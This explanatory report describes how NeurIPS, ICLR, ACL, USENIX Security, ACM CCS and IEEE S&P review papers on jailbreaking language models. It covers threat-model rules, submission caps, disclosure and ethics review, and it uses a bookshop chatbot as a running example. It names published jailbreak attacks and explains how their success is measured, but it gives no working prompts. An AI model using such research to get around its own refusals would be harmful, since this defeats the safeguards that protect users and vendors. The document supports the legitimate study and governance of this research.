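# How machine learning and security conferences review papers on jailbreaking language models

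## What a jailbreak paper is and how the six conferences review it

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. Since 2023, researchers have written many papers that present new jailbreaks, measure known ones or propose defences. They have submitted these papers to three conferences on machine learning and language processing: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They have also submitted them to three computer security conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE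 S&P).

In both fields, a conference is a publication venue as well as a meeting. Authors submit a finished paper anonymously, several experts review it, and the programme chairs accept or reject it. The conferences differ in how often authors can submit, what they may do after a rejection, and how much of the process is public.

### Terms

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, a bookshop chain might train a chatbot that recommends crime novels never to give away an ending. The chatbot would then refuse to tell a customer the murderer's name. If the customer rewords the question and the chatbot names the murderer, the reworded question is a jailbreak.

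To measure how well the rewording works, a researcher would try it on many novels. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attack gets the forbidden answer. If the rewording gets the endings of 60 out of 100 novels, the rate is 60%. In real papers the test requests are harmful, but researchers calculate the rate the same way.

The judge, which can be a keyword rule, a second language model or a person, decides whether an answer counts as a success. The choice of judge can change the result a good deal. Suppose the chatbot stops refusing for 75 of the 100 novels but names the wrong character for 15 of those. A keyword rule that looks only for phrases of refusal counts 75 successes, while a person who knows the novels counts 60. The number of tries also affects the result. If tries are independent, an attack that works one time in ten will work at least once in ten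 tries about 65% of the time.

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can reach and what the attacker wants. For the bookshop, the attacker might be a customer who has only the chat window and wants one ending, or an employee who can copy and alter the model's files. If an attack needs the files, the chain learns little from it about what customers could do. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 also requires authors in the machine learning security track to address whether the attack works across different models and how practical it is.

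The vendor is the company that develops or operates the model under attack. In the example, this is the chain, and also the developer if the chain rents its chatbot from one. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it before making it public. The researcher writes to the chain, gives it some weeks to repair the chatbot, and then publishes.

### The parts of a jailbreak paper

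Most jailbreak papers follow a similar structure. The authors describe a method for producing inputs, which may be a human technique, a program that repeatedly varies a text, or a search that uses the model's internal values. They choose target models, usually a mix of commercial systems that they reach over the internet and models whose files anyone can download. They also take or assemble a set of harmful requests and choose a judge. The main result is a table of attack success rates that compares the new method with older ones, with a row for each method and a column for each model. A paper on a defence has much the same table, but its authors want low rates.

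The programme of USENIX Security 2025, held in August of that year, gives an idea of the range. dblp's *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, has a session on jailbreaking and prompt stealing with nine papers, five of which have a form of the word "jailbreak" in their titles:

- Russinovich, Salem and Eldan presented Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of a conversation.
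- Gong and colleagues presented PAPILLON, which borrows from fuzz testing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs.
- Krauß, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko presented TwinBreak, which relies on pairs of related prompts.
- Zhang and colleagues combined an automatic attack with a benchmark for defences.
- Wang and colleagues presented a defence, SelfDefend.

In another session, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper presented a paper on the safety filters of an image generator. That edition of the security conference therefore had at least six such titles.

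A yearly count of jailbreak papers alone is hard to find. The nearest substitute is a list at Waseda University that continues an older one by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. It covers all of adversarial machine learning, including attacks on face recognition, malware detectors and robots, so it can't show how much of the growth since 2023 came from jailbreaks. A classifier trained on Carlini's 13,697 entries picks out new papers on the preprint server arXiv. It found 2,806 between September 15, 2025 and September 1, 2026, which is about eight a day and a fifth as many as Carlini's whole list. It found 226 in August 2026, slightly below the monthly average for the period, so there was no obvious rise at the end.

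The machine learning conferences receive many more papers. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions on all topics for its 2026 edition, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four per reviewer. Jailbreak papers are among those submissions and share the same pool of reviewers.

### From submission to decision

Suppose a team has finished a paper on a new jailbreak and has to choose where to send it.

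NeurIPS takes submissions once a year. Its *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of May 6, 2026, with decisions on September 24. The team uploads the paper to OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions, reviews and discussion. Reviewers write their reviews, and an area chair, who oversees them, summarizes their reasons and remaining concerns in a meta-review. The team then writes replies of up to 10,000 characters for each review, which the reviewers can't yet see. Next, the team, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper together, and finally the reviewers and area chair continue without the team. The replies may contain new results, but the team may not upload a revised paper, and the recommendation is based on the original version.

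ICLR also uses OpenReview, and its 2027 edition is under way. According to its call for papers, submissions closed on September 25, 2026, and ICLR plans to release reviews on November 5 and decisions on December 16. (Its author guidelines give dates seven to nine days earlier.) Reviews are public as soon as they are released, and anyone with an OpenReview account can comment under their own name. Authors can also revise the paper during the discussion, so if a reviewer wants to see the attack on another model, they can run the test and add the result before the decision. At NeurIPS, they could report that result only in a reply.

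ACL separates reviewing from acceptance. The team submits to ACL Rolling Review, a shared pool of reviewers with several deadlines a year, and receives reviews and a meta-review. It can then revise and resubmit, or "commit" the paper with its reviews to a conference, whose chairs decide whether to accept it. For the 2026 meeting, ACL set a submission deadline of January 5 and released the reviews on March 10. According to ACL's *Main Conference* page, if a paper misses the main programme, the chairs consider it for Findings, a separate ACL publication.

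The three security conferences use HotCRP, software through which authors, reviewers and chairs exchange papers and reviews privately. They take submissions in more than one cycle a year and reject the weakest papers early so that reviewers can spend more time on the others. For its 2027 edition, USENIX set a first deadline of August 25, 2026 and early rejections on October 6. Authors whose papers remain can write a rebuttal, a reply to the reviewers, from November 5 to 12, and they learn the decision on December 3. The second cycle runs from January 26 to May 6, 2027. ACM CCS ran its two 2026 cycles from January 14 to April 9 and from April 29 to July 17, with only three or four days for the rebuttal in each.

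At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, authors write a rebuttal if their paper reaches the second round of reviewing. The committee chooses between two forms of rebuttal. Only the interactive form allows new material, and only if the reviewers asked for it. Authors who submit any other new material face immediate rejection.

NeurIPS takes the longest to decide, with 141 days between the paper deadline and the decision in 2026. The wait is 100 days in the first cycle of USENIX Security 2027, 82 days at ICLR 2027, and 85 and 79 days in the two cycles of ACM CCS 2026. The security conferences treat nearly acceptable papers differently. USENIX can accept one subject to the approval of a shepherd, a committee member who checks the final changes. ACM CCS can ask for a minor revision, including small experiments, within the same cycle. IEEE S&P has no conditional acceptance, so authors can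 add an important missing test to a jailbreak paper only in the rebuttal, and only if the reviewers ask for it.

Each conference also has its own rules on scope and its own process for referring ethically doubtful papers to an ethics committee. Either can stop a paper before the ordinary reviewers have finished judging its merits.

### Submission caps and resubmission

Almost all of these conferences now limit how much one person can submit. The security conferences count papers per cycle.

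| Conference and edition | Limit per author | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | No number in the handbook's rules for authors | Next annual deadline |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers; one if no author on it qualifies as a reviewer | Free to go elsewhere at once |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20 papers; 5 as first or joint first author | Revision and resubmission, except after the lowest scores |
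| USENIX Security 2027 | 7 per cycle | No move from the first cycle to the second |
| ACM CCS 2026 | 7 per cycle | No move from the first cycle to the second |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | 6 per cycle | One year's wait, counted from the original submission |

Some conferences penalize authors more harshly than others for exceeding the submission limit. USENIX keeps the seven papers with the lowest submission numbers, and ICLR removes excess papers at random. IEEE S&P rejects every paper the author registered in that cycle.

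To explain their reasoning, the ICLR chairs reported that about 20% of submissions to the 2026 edition had no author who served as a reviewer. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these (rejected them without full review) and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. The limit of 20 will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The chairs wrote that they could have defended a much lower limit, but didn't want to penalise junior researchers at short notice for the habits of large laboratories.

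ACL Rolling Review goes further by tying submissions to reviewing capacity. From October 2026, it guarantees a review only if a submission comes with a qualified person to do review work, and each person can cover at most two submissions. A paper with a meta-review score of 1.5 must skip the next cycle. A paper with a score of 1 can never be resubmitted, although a later passage in the same call allows it after a wholesale revision.

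The one-year wait to resubmit a rejected paper to IEEE S&P is a serious drawback for a jailbreak paper, because the vendor may well have changed or replaced the target models by then. The chairs count even a completely rewritten paper as a resubmission if its intellectual contribution is the same. But the wait applies only to IEEE S&P. A team can send its rejected paper to another security conference, such as USENIX Security, or to a machine learning conference, such as ICLR, at the next deadline. So the two groups of conferences will sometimes have reviewed the same paper, and readers can tell little from an acceptance about how many other conferences rejected it.

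### Which records outsiders can read

ICLR is the most open of the six. All submissions, including rejected and withdrawn ones, stay on OpenReview with their reviews, and the authors' names appear after the decisions. NeurIPS publishes the reviews, meta-reviews and author discussion of accepted papers. Authors have two weeks to choose to make a rejected paper public, and many probably prefer not to.

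ACL Rolling Review uses the same website as ICLR and NeurIPS but keeps its reviews closed. The blog that carries its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* also describes an opt-in collection of review data for research.

Among the security conferences, only IEEE S&P publishes a meta-review with each accepted paper. The meta-review appears in the paper's final version, runs to under 500 words, and gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and any remaining concerns. The authors can add a reply of the same length. They see a draft of the meta-review first, and the shepherd removes any concern they address while preparing the final version. USENIX Security and ACM CCS treat submissions as confidential, and only the authors and the committee see the reviews.

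This skews the evidence on jailbreak papers towards ICLR and NeurIPS. Only ICLR routinely shows why reviewers rejected a jailbreak paper. The NeurIPS record leans towards accepted papers, and the IEEE S&P record covers only accepted papers and leaves out the objections that authors resolved. ICLR reviews would probably seem harsher than IEEE S&P meta-reviews, but the difference might come entirely from what each conference publishes. The absence of a published objection from USENIX Security or ACM CCS doesn't show that their reviewers overlooked a weakness. For those two conferences, the usable evidence is mostly their published rules and the papers they accepted.

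Even the ICLR record has a gap. In November 2025, a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions began to circulate, and a commenter posted the identities of reviewers on 600 papers. ICLR (2025) deleted the comments, froze public commenting and returned the reviews to an earlier state. The public reviews for ICLR 2026 may therefore lack changes that reviewers made during the discussion, including any they made because an author's reply persuaded them.

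## Which jailbreak papers each conference accepts for review

A conference can reject a jailbreak paper because it is on the wrong subject, which chairs call "out of scope", or because it isn't good enough. A history journal, for example, would reject even an excellent paper on beetles as out of scope.

Chairs can often reject an out-of-scope paper without full review, which is called desk rejection. The authors then get no expert opinion on their experiments, and better experiments may not help them next time. For 2027, USENIX lists scope and insufficient quality as separate grounds for desk rejection, and the chairs may also desk-reject a paper for any other reason they consider necessary.

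The two grounds can overlap, because a conference can include a standard of quality in its definition of scope. If the history journal considered only papers based on archives in at least two countries, a history paper based on one archive would be out of scope, even though the real objection is that it has too little evidence. The rules for machine learning papers at USENIX Security and ACM CCS work partly this way.

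### USENIX Security

USENIX's 2027 guidance for authors on machine learning papers lists jailbreaks among the relevant attacks. The list also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process, and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.

Not every jailbreak paper is eligible, however. USENIX Security is a systems security conference, and a machine learning paper has to be relevant to that wider community, which includes researchers on operating systems, networks and hardware. The chairs desk-reject papers they consider out of scope. They might reject a paper that reports a higher attack success rate on a standard set of requests but doesn't describe the consequences for a system that contains the model. In the bookshop example, a paper could describe these consequences by showing that a customer who gets past the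 chatbot's refusals can also read other customers' orders.

Authors should also provide a threat model that covers four points:

- **Attacker:** who would carry out the attack.
- **Threat surface:** the parts of the system that the attacker can act on, such as the model, a filter that checks its answers or the documents it reads.
- **Generality:** how widely the attack works.
- **Practicality:** whether someone could carry out the attack under real conditions, given its cost and the access it needs.

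USENIX doesn't define generality or practicality, so these descriptions use their ordinary meanings. The guidance also uses "should" rather than "must", and it mentions desk rejection for papers that are out of scope but not explicitly for papers without a threat model. Leaving out a threat model is still risky, because USENIX's 2027 call tells authors to read the guidance "to prevent desk rejection", and it is hard to show that a paper is about security if it names no attacker.

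Similarly, the guidance requires papers on robustness, which is how well a model copes with unusual inputs, to involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system. If customers' accidental spelling mistakes sometimes make the bookshop's chatbot reveal an ending, a paper on the problem would probably be out of scope for USENIX Security, but it could be in scope if customers misspell words on purpose to get the ending.

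Authors also have to choose the right field for their paper. USENIX sends papers that use machine learning to solve a security problem to the field of that problem, and it does the same with some attacks on such systems. For example, an attack on a machine learning system that detects phishing websites belongs under web security. A jailbreak of a chatbot that screens suspicious websites would probably belong there too, while a jailbreak of a general-purpose chatbot fits the field for machine learning security.

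The guidance appears to date from the 2026 edition. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), which covers the 2025 edition, lists "Security of AI" as a topic but sets no special conditions for machine learning papers. The guidance and the four-part threat model appear in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025), a July 2025 version of the 2026 call. USENIX left them out of its summary of the main changes, so a returning author could easily have missed them. USENIX probably accepted the jailbreak papers in the 2025 programme before the guidance existed, so those papers are weak evidence of what the chairs accept under it.

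### ACM CCS

ACM CCS included a note on machine learning papers in its 2026 call. The sentence on the four parts of the threat model is almost the same as the one in the USENIX guidance, so one conference probably adapted it from the other. But ACM CCS is stricter. Authors in its machine learning track "must" provide the threat model, and ACM CCS explains generality with an example: the authors demonstrate that the attack works across model architectures or families, not only on one specific model. (A model family is a group of related models, usually from one developer.)

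Every submission to ACM CCS needs a statement of about 200 words on why it fits its track. Authors who believe their paper belongs in the machine learning track without a threat model can ask for an exception, but they have to justify it in this statement and explain why they didn't choose a track such as web security or software security. The choice matters because each track has its own chairs and committee. Authors can't change the track after registration, although the chairs can move a paper.

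The threat model also has to be plausible, meaning the scenario could occur in practice, and the paper has to link its evaluation to that scenario.

The note ends with a description of good and unsuitable papers. Strong submissions contribute something that others can generalize from, such as a framework for assessing risk, an attack pattern that works across models or a defence with a clear justification. ACM CCS considers several other types of paper out of scope:

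- collections of examples
- trial-and-error probes
- approaches that lack methodical rigor
- purely theoretical work on machine learning with no actionable security insight
- studies of generic properties, such as robustness to natural noise, with no clear security implications

Some of these scope rules are in effect standards of quality. A list of 50 prompts that got past a chatbot has the same subject as a controlled comparison of those prompts, but a different method, which reviewers would normally judge. Because ACM CCS treats the difference as a matter of scope, its chairs can reject the list at their discretion. If they don't, reviewers can still count the same weakness against it, since they also judge papers on practical importance and quality of execution.

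It is unclear how much ACM CCS's exclusion of "trial-and-error probes" covers, because fuzz testing, the standard security technique that PAPILLON borrows from, is a form of trial and error. The rule is probably aimed at unsystematic attempts, where researchers try wordings until one works and can't explain how they chose them or how many failed. Authors who are unsure can ask the chairs before they submit.

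The ACM CCS note lists prompt injection and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) as relevant attacks. It doesn't mention jailbreaks, but it doesn't exclude them either, since the listed attacks are only examples. A jailbreak paper may still need a slightly fuller track statement at ACM CCS than at USENIX Security, whose list includes jailbreaks.

The origin of the ACM CCS note is less clear than that of the USENIX guidance. ACM CCS's 2024 *Program Committee* page lists chairs for the "Machine Learning and Security" track. By 2026 the track was called "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning", which fits the instruction to send papers that merely use machine learning to other tracks. The new name doesn't show when ACM CCS began requiring the four-part threat model.

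### IEEE S&P and the machine learning conferences

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) has a broader rule. The topics in its *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* include "Novel attacks on ML systems", which covers jailbreaks. The chairs may reject a paper as out of scope, without full review, if it has no clear application to security or privacy. There appears to be no four-part test, so a paper on a jailbreak that works on only one model would mainly have to convince the reviewers, who may ask how new or important it is.

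For 2027, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires authors who use or study generative AI to disclose this and give their reasons in a separate field when they register a paper. This applies to every paper on jailbreaking language models. The organizers based the policy on one from IEEE SaTML 2026, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. If authors break it, the chairs can desk-reject the paper and ban all its authors from submitting for more than a year.

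The penalty is severe, but a team that studies jailbreaks can easily meet the requirement. It can explain in a few sentences why it needs a language model, since jailbreaks can't be studied without one. Authors must use the field to justify their choice of subject, whereas the ACM CCS note allows a paper to be excluded because of how its authors carried out the research.

A scope rejection could also delay authors longer at IEEE S&P. If the chairs reject a paper without reviews because of its formatting or because it reveals the authors' names, the authors can resubmit it in the next cycle. The chairs make no such exception for scope, so the usual one-year wait presumably applies. ACM CCS lets authors resubmit to its second cycle after an "administrative" rejection without reviews, which may or may not include a rejection for scope.

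NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL cover machine learning and language processing, so a paper on how language models respond to hostile inputs would presumably fit their scope without an argument about systems security. That makes them a natural place to submit a paper that a security conference has rejected as too remote from real systems. But neither their scope nor the security conferences' rules show whether they have similar restrictions, such as conditions on the threat model, or how strictly their reviewers treat an attack on a single chatbot.

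### Surveys and replications

The security conferences also differ on papers that present no new attack or defence. USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both accept systematization of knowledge papers, which organize existing research and draw new conclusions from it. A team could submit a paper that sorts three years of jailbreaks into types and shows which types the current defences miss. The paper would have to do more than summarize, because ordinary surveys don't fit this category at either conference. ACM CCS accepts neither surveys nor systematization papers.

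USENIX Security dropped its replication category for 2027. For 2026, it invited papers that verify, refute or refine earlier results, and authors could mark them as replications. A study that reran ten published jailbreaks with a stricter judge would have fitted this category well. The team would now have to present it as ordinary research and persuade reviewers that it is original, which could be difficult if the main finding is that older success rates were too high.

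### The four-part test applied to two attacks

Suppose one team writes a prompt by hand that gets a popular chatbot to answer 40 of 50 harmful requests, but hasn't tried it on any other model. A second team writes a program that searches for successful inputs on models it can download. Those inputs also work on commercial models from three other developers, for 20 to 30 of the same 50 requests.

| Part of the threat model | Hand-written prompt | Automated attack |
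|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone with an account | Someone who can program and rent computing power |
| Threat surface | The chat window of one product | The chat windows of several products |
| Generality | Unknown beyond one chatbot | Works on models from several developers |
| Practicality | Free and immediate | Costly to develop, then cheap to reuse |

The hand-written prompt does well on three of the four parts. Its attacker is realistic, its threat surface is clear, and it is easier to use than the automated attack. It also has the higher success rate on its one target. But its generality is weak, and ACM CCS would probably reject the paper for that. The team has no evidence that the attack works on a second model, and a single prompt found by trying different wordings looks much like a trial-and-error probe.

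The result at USENIX Security is less certain. Read literally, the guidance requires authors to state how general an attack is, and the first team could meet that requirement by stating that it tested only one chatbot. Its case for acceptance would then depend on the attack's relevance to systems security. The team might argue that one successful prompt exposes many users if the chatbot can send email or change files, but this argument is much weaker if the chatbot can only produce text.

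The paper on the automated attack has a good chance of meeting the scope rules at both conferences, but it could still fail them. If the program had to send 100,000 queries to each commercial model, the attack would be impractical, because the vendor might block the account long before it succeeded. The paper could also fail if it described an attacker with only a chat window but tested the attack mainly on models whose files the second team controlled. Even if the paper is in scope, reviewers may find that it adds little to earlier automated attacks.

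The first team could strengthen its paper without automating anything. It could identify which feature of the wording seems to matter, write 20 versions of the prompt with that feature and 20 without it, and test all 40 on models from several developers. If the versions with the feature succeeded much more often, the team would have an attack pattern and some evidence of why it works. If they succeeded only on the original chatbot, the paper would be more rigorous but still weak on generality.

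### Whether scope rules exclude cheap attacks

These rules may exclude the attacks that matter most in practice. Most people who want to get past a chatbot's refusals won't rent computers to search for an attack. They will try a few wordings or copy a prompt from someone else. If conferences favour attacks that transfer across model families, they could publish detailed research on sophisticated attacks and little on simple ones.

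The number of models an attack works on is also a poor measure of harm. A prompt that works only on a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do more damage than an attack that works on ten models few people use. The condition is also harder for small teams to meet, because testing several commercial models costs money.

The review rules leave some room for papers on attacks that take little effort. Both conferences ask about practicality, which favors these attacks, and ACM CCS wants threat models that could occur in practice. ACM CCS also lists "systematic problem characterizations" among strong contributions. For example, a team could collect several hundred prompts that real users share, sort them by technique, and measure which ones work on which models and for how long. The paper would offer a general result even if every attack in it were written by hand with little effort.

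A study of how people find and share jailbreaks might also fit USENIX's 2027 call. The call's topics include measurements of human behaviour and security, under a heading for measurement studies that the 2026 call didn't have. The study would still need to show a clear application to the security of computing systems.

This reply works for low-effort attacks as a group, but not for a single new one. A researcher who finds one effective prompt on one widely used chatbot has a result that the vendor should know about but that ACM CCS might not review. That seems reasonable if conference papers are meant to teach other researchers something that remains true after the vendor fixes the chatbot. It is less reasonable if readers treat the published papers as a guide to what attackers do, because the rules would make low-effort, isolated attacks look rarer than they are.

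## What sends a jailbreak paper to ethics review

A jailbreak paper can be in scope and technically sound and still worry its reviewers. The authors may have sent thousands of harmful requests to a company's chatbot, asked people to read disturbing answers, or described a method that readers could misuse. A conference can bring such concerns to the people who can act on them in three ways:

- A reviewer flags the paper, usually by ticking a box on the review form.
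- The conference requires a statement on ethics from all authors, whatever their subject.
- The conference requires a statement from authors whose research involves certain topics, such as experiments on people or new methods of attack.

Reviewer flags, general ethics statements and topic rules depend on different people noticing a problem. Flags depend on reviewers, who read mainly for technical quality. When a general statement is required, authors have to think about ethics before they submit, but they may decide too quickly that nothing in their work needs discussion. With a topic rule, authors know more precisely what to write about, but the organizers have to foresee the problem.

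After any of these, ethics reviewers may examine the paper, but they usually only advise. The chairs decide whether to accept it.

### Ethics flags at NeurIPS

NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 and expanded it the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes how it worked. A reviewer or area chair flagged a paper by ticking a box and could pick the kinds of expertise it needed from a list. An algorithm then assigned two ethics reviewers, who joined the discussion of the paper and could talk to its authors. They reviewed even flagged papers that were unlikely to be accepted, because the organizers wanted to educate authors rather than police them.

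In 2023, the form listed eight areas of concern:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms
- responsible research practice
- inappropriate potential applications and impact
- research integrity
- failure to comply with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics

None of these is specific to attacks on models. A reviewer with doubts about a jailbreak paper would probably choose "privacy and security" or "inappropriate potential applications and impact". The choice determines who examines the paper. In 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and bias, but only 34 in privacy and security. The example NeurIPS gave for privacy and security was consent, so some of the 34 may have known more about personal data than about attacks.

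NeurIPS recruited many of its ethics reviewers from outside machine learning. It invited 328 people in 2022, and 128 agreed. In 2023, 396 people served.

Ethics reviewers most often recommend that authors discuss a risk or limitation more fully. They can also recommend new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who may have the code, but they can't reject a paper. In 2021, the programme chairs and the ethics review chairs decided the serious cases together. According to NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, area chairs make the decision based on the ethics reviewers' recommendation, and reject papers only for gross violations.

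The 2023 guidelines give a new adversarial attack as an example of a method that might hand too much power to malicious people. For such methods, NeurIPS expects defences or other ways to reduce the harm. A jailbreak paper that reports a high attack success rate but doesn't discuss defences could therefore be flagged, even if its experiments harmed nobody. The authors wouldn't necessarily need a working defence. They could, for example, explain which kinds of filter stop the attack and which don't.

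Few papers are rejected because of an ethics flag. In 2021, the chairs accepted eight main-track papers on condition that the authors address an ethical problem, and all eight were eventually published. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors couldn't realistically make the necessary changes in time for the final version.

Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate that year, 16% against 25.6% for all submissions. Only one paper was rejected on ethical grounds, so the flags themselves can't explain most of the gap. Some reviewers flagged papers simply because they disliked them, for example because the authors had presented their results badly.

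### How often NeurIPS reviewers flag papers

NeurIPS published counts for the first three years after the pilot. The table covers the main track.

| Edition | Submissions | Flagged papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 or 419 | 3.5% or 4.0% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |

The organizers published two totals of flagged papers for NeurIPS 2022. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419, while a table of preliminary statistics from NeurIPS (2023) gives 362. The flag rate may therefore have risen or fallen slightly over the period, but it stayed between about 3% and 4%.

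The percentages that NeurIPS printed for each area in 2023 also appear to be wrong. They match the counts divided by 362, the total for 2022, instead of 395, the total for 2023. For example, reviewers flagged 91 papers for privacy and security, which is 23.0% of 395, but the printed figure is 25.1%. The number of papers flagged for privacy and security was up from 63 in 2022. Part of the increase probably comes from the form, since reviewers had to name at least one area in 2023, whereas 80 of the flagged papers in 2022 had none.

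A team that has built a collection of harmful requests might submit it to the separate track for datasets and benchmarks. Reviewers there flagged 107 of 976 papers in 2023, or 11%, more than three times the rate in the main track. Luccioni and colleagues counted 81 flagged papers in that track in 2022 and found that 31 had real ethical problems. They considered 25 of the 31 serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Most of the problems they described concerned consent, privacy and the collection of personal data. Requests that researchers wrote themselves would raise fewer of these issues than requests copied from users' conversations.

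These figures describe past practice and are not a guide to current practice. Researchers only began submitting jailbreak papers in large numbers in 2023, and the counts don't separate them from other security papers.

Whether a paper was flagged in 2021 also depended partly on chance. Only 8 of the 9,122 submissions received a flag from more than one reviewer. In an experiment, NeurIPS had two independent committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Random flagging would produce an overlap of one paper or none, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of a flag from the other.

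Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. When two of them reviewed the same paper, they disagreed on whether it had an ethical issue about 26% of the time, and both found none about 35% of the time. These shares are calculated from percentages that Bengio and colleagues reported. So if two teams submit similar jailbreak papers, one may have to answer questions about ethics while the other doesn't, and the first team may get contradictory advice.

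The form caused part of the trouble in 2022 because technical reviewers could explain an ethics flag only by choosing a category. They flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing one. The organizers examined all 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

Reviewers also missed papers they should have flagged. The organizers used keyword searches to find these, and gave as examples facial recognition, surveillance, the generation of biometric data, and datasets that their creators had withdrawn. A search for those terms would be unlikely to find a jailbreak paper.

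### What ethics reviewers object to in attack papers

The NeurIPS retrospectives summarize problems across many papers and don't discuss the review of any particular jailbreak. The closest example is in a 2021 list of common problems by Bengio and colleagues, which included cases where researchers attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately informing the organization concerned. The list also included text generators that could produce misinformation, where authors hadn't thought enough about misuse.

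Both concerns also apply to jailbreaks. Authors who haven't contacted the vendor can often still do so during the review, and those who have ignored misuse may only need to add a discussion of it. Neither correction usually requires a new experiment, which may help explain why so few flagged papers are rejected on ethical grounds.

ICLR and ACL also review papers for ethics. ICLR has a code of ethics. ACL Rolling Review has authors fill in a checklist and lets reviewers flag papers, so either the authors' answers or a reviewer's concern can draw attention to a jailbreak paper. The NeurIPS flag rates may not apply to either conference, since the number and type of flags probably depend on the form and the advice reviewers receive.

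### Research ethics committees at security conferences

Arguments about studies of computer networks and software led security researchers to adopt ethics review. One case sped up this change more than most. Researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without asking the kernel's maintainers. IEEE S&P accepted their paper for 2021, but they withdrew it after a public controversy.

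*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, uses conference documents and interviews to trace what followed. IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. USENIX Security's first committee consisted of 15 experienced programme committee members.

The process usually begins when a reviewer flags the paper, as at NeurIPS. One or two members of the ethics committee then read it and send questions to the authors through HotCRP. For a jailbreak paper, they might ask how many requests the team sent to a commercial service, who read the model's answers and whether the vendor knows about the jailbreak. If the replies resolve the committee's concerns, the paper continues through ordinary review. Otherwise, the committee can recommend rejection, but the programme chairs decide. Chairs have sometimes published a controversial paper with a statement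 on its ethics.

These committees are mostly made up of security researchers, who know how attacks work but may have no training in ethics. In 2025, USENIX Security tried to make up for this by adding philosophers and pairing them with technical members. This seems well suited to jailbreak papers, because a philosopher may see that the authors have ignored people the attack could harm, while a security researcher can tell whether the attack is new enough to increase that risk.

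ACM CCS instead leaves ethical questions to the chairs of each track, and as of early 2026, Hantke and colleagues saw no sign that it planned a central committee for that year's edition. The chairs of the machine learning track would therefore handle most jailbreak papers. They should understand the attacks well, but without a central committee, chairs of different tracks could more easily treat similar cases differently. A jailbreak paper in the web security track, for example, might face stricter or milder questions than one in the machine learning track.

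ACM CCS also tells authors that they don't strictly need approval from an institutional review board, a committee at a university or other institution that approves research on people. Authors have to explain the ethics of their work beyond what such a board would require. This requirement suits jailbreak research because a board may decide that a chatbot study doesn't involve human subjects and never consider how readers could use the attack.

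### Ethics statements at USENIX Security

USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its 2013 call for papers, in a single sentence. For 2025, it became the first of the leading security conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Authors received one extra page to cover both ethics and open science. They also had to attest that they had read the rules, that they believed they had done the research ethically, and that their paper contained a marked ethics section.

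The requirement surprised many authors. USENIX's August 2024 call had listed "New guidelines for ethics considerations" and the extra page among the main changes, and an author who read only that list could have thought both were optional. Hantke and colleagues report that more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle were rejected, primarily because they lacked ethics sections.

According to the programme chairs' message, they rejected 350 of the 2,385 submissions to the 2025 edition (14.7%) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. This is consistent with the earlier figure if the first cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, roughly half the total. But the chairs' count covers every breach of the policies, so if they rejected any papers for breaking other rules, the share rejected over ethics sections alone must have been lower. That share reflects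 whether authors included an ethics section, so it doesn't mean that the chairs found a fifth of the research unethical.

If the first-cycle rate was above 20%, the second-cycle rate was at most about 9%. For the second cycle, USENIX had specified the section's title and its place directly before the references. Authors had probably also heard about the earlier rejections.

In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX required authors to consider ethics thoroughly but let them choose how. For 2026, authors had to write an appendix of up to one page containing a stakeholder analysis, or justify another approach. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) cites this requirement as an example of what conferences now expect, and suggests that authors often neglect ethics because they don't realize what harm their work could do.

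Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, authors list the stakeholders, meaning anyone the research might affect, including companies, the research team and society at large. They describe how the experiments and the publication could affect each stakeholder, and explain which ethical principles they applied, which harms they reduced and which remain. They also justify both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it.

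A team might test a bookshop chain's chatbot, which refuses to reveal endings, by trying 50 wordings on each of 100 novels. The chain pays for the computing needed to answer these 5,000 requests, and its customers may have to wait longer for answers. The team could first test the wordings on 20 novels, which takes 1,000 requests, and drop those that fail. Publishing the successful wordings affects other people, such as novelists whose endings become easier to find. The team might therefore be right to run the experiment but wrong to publish those wordings immediately.

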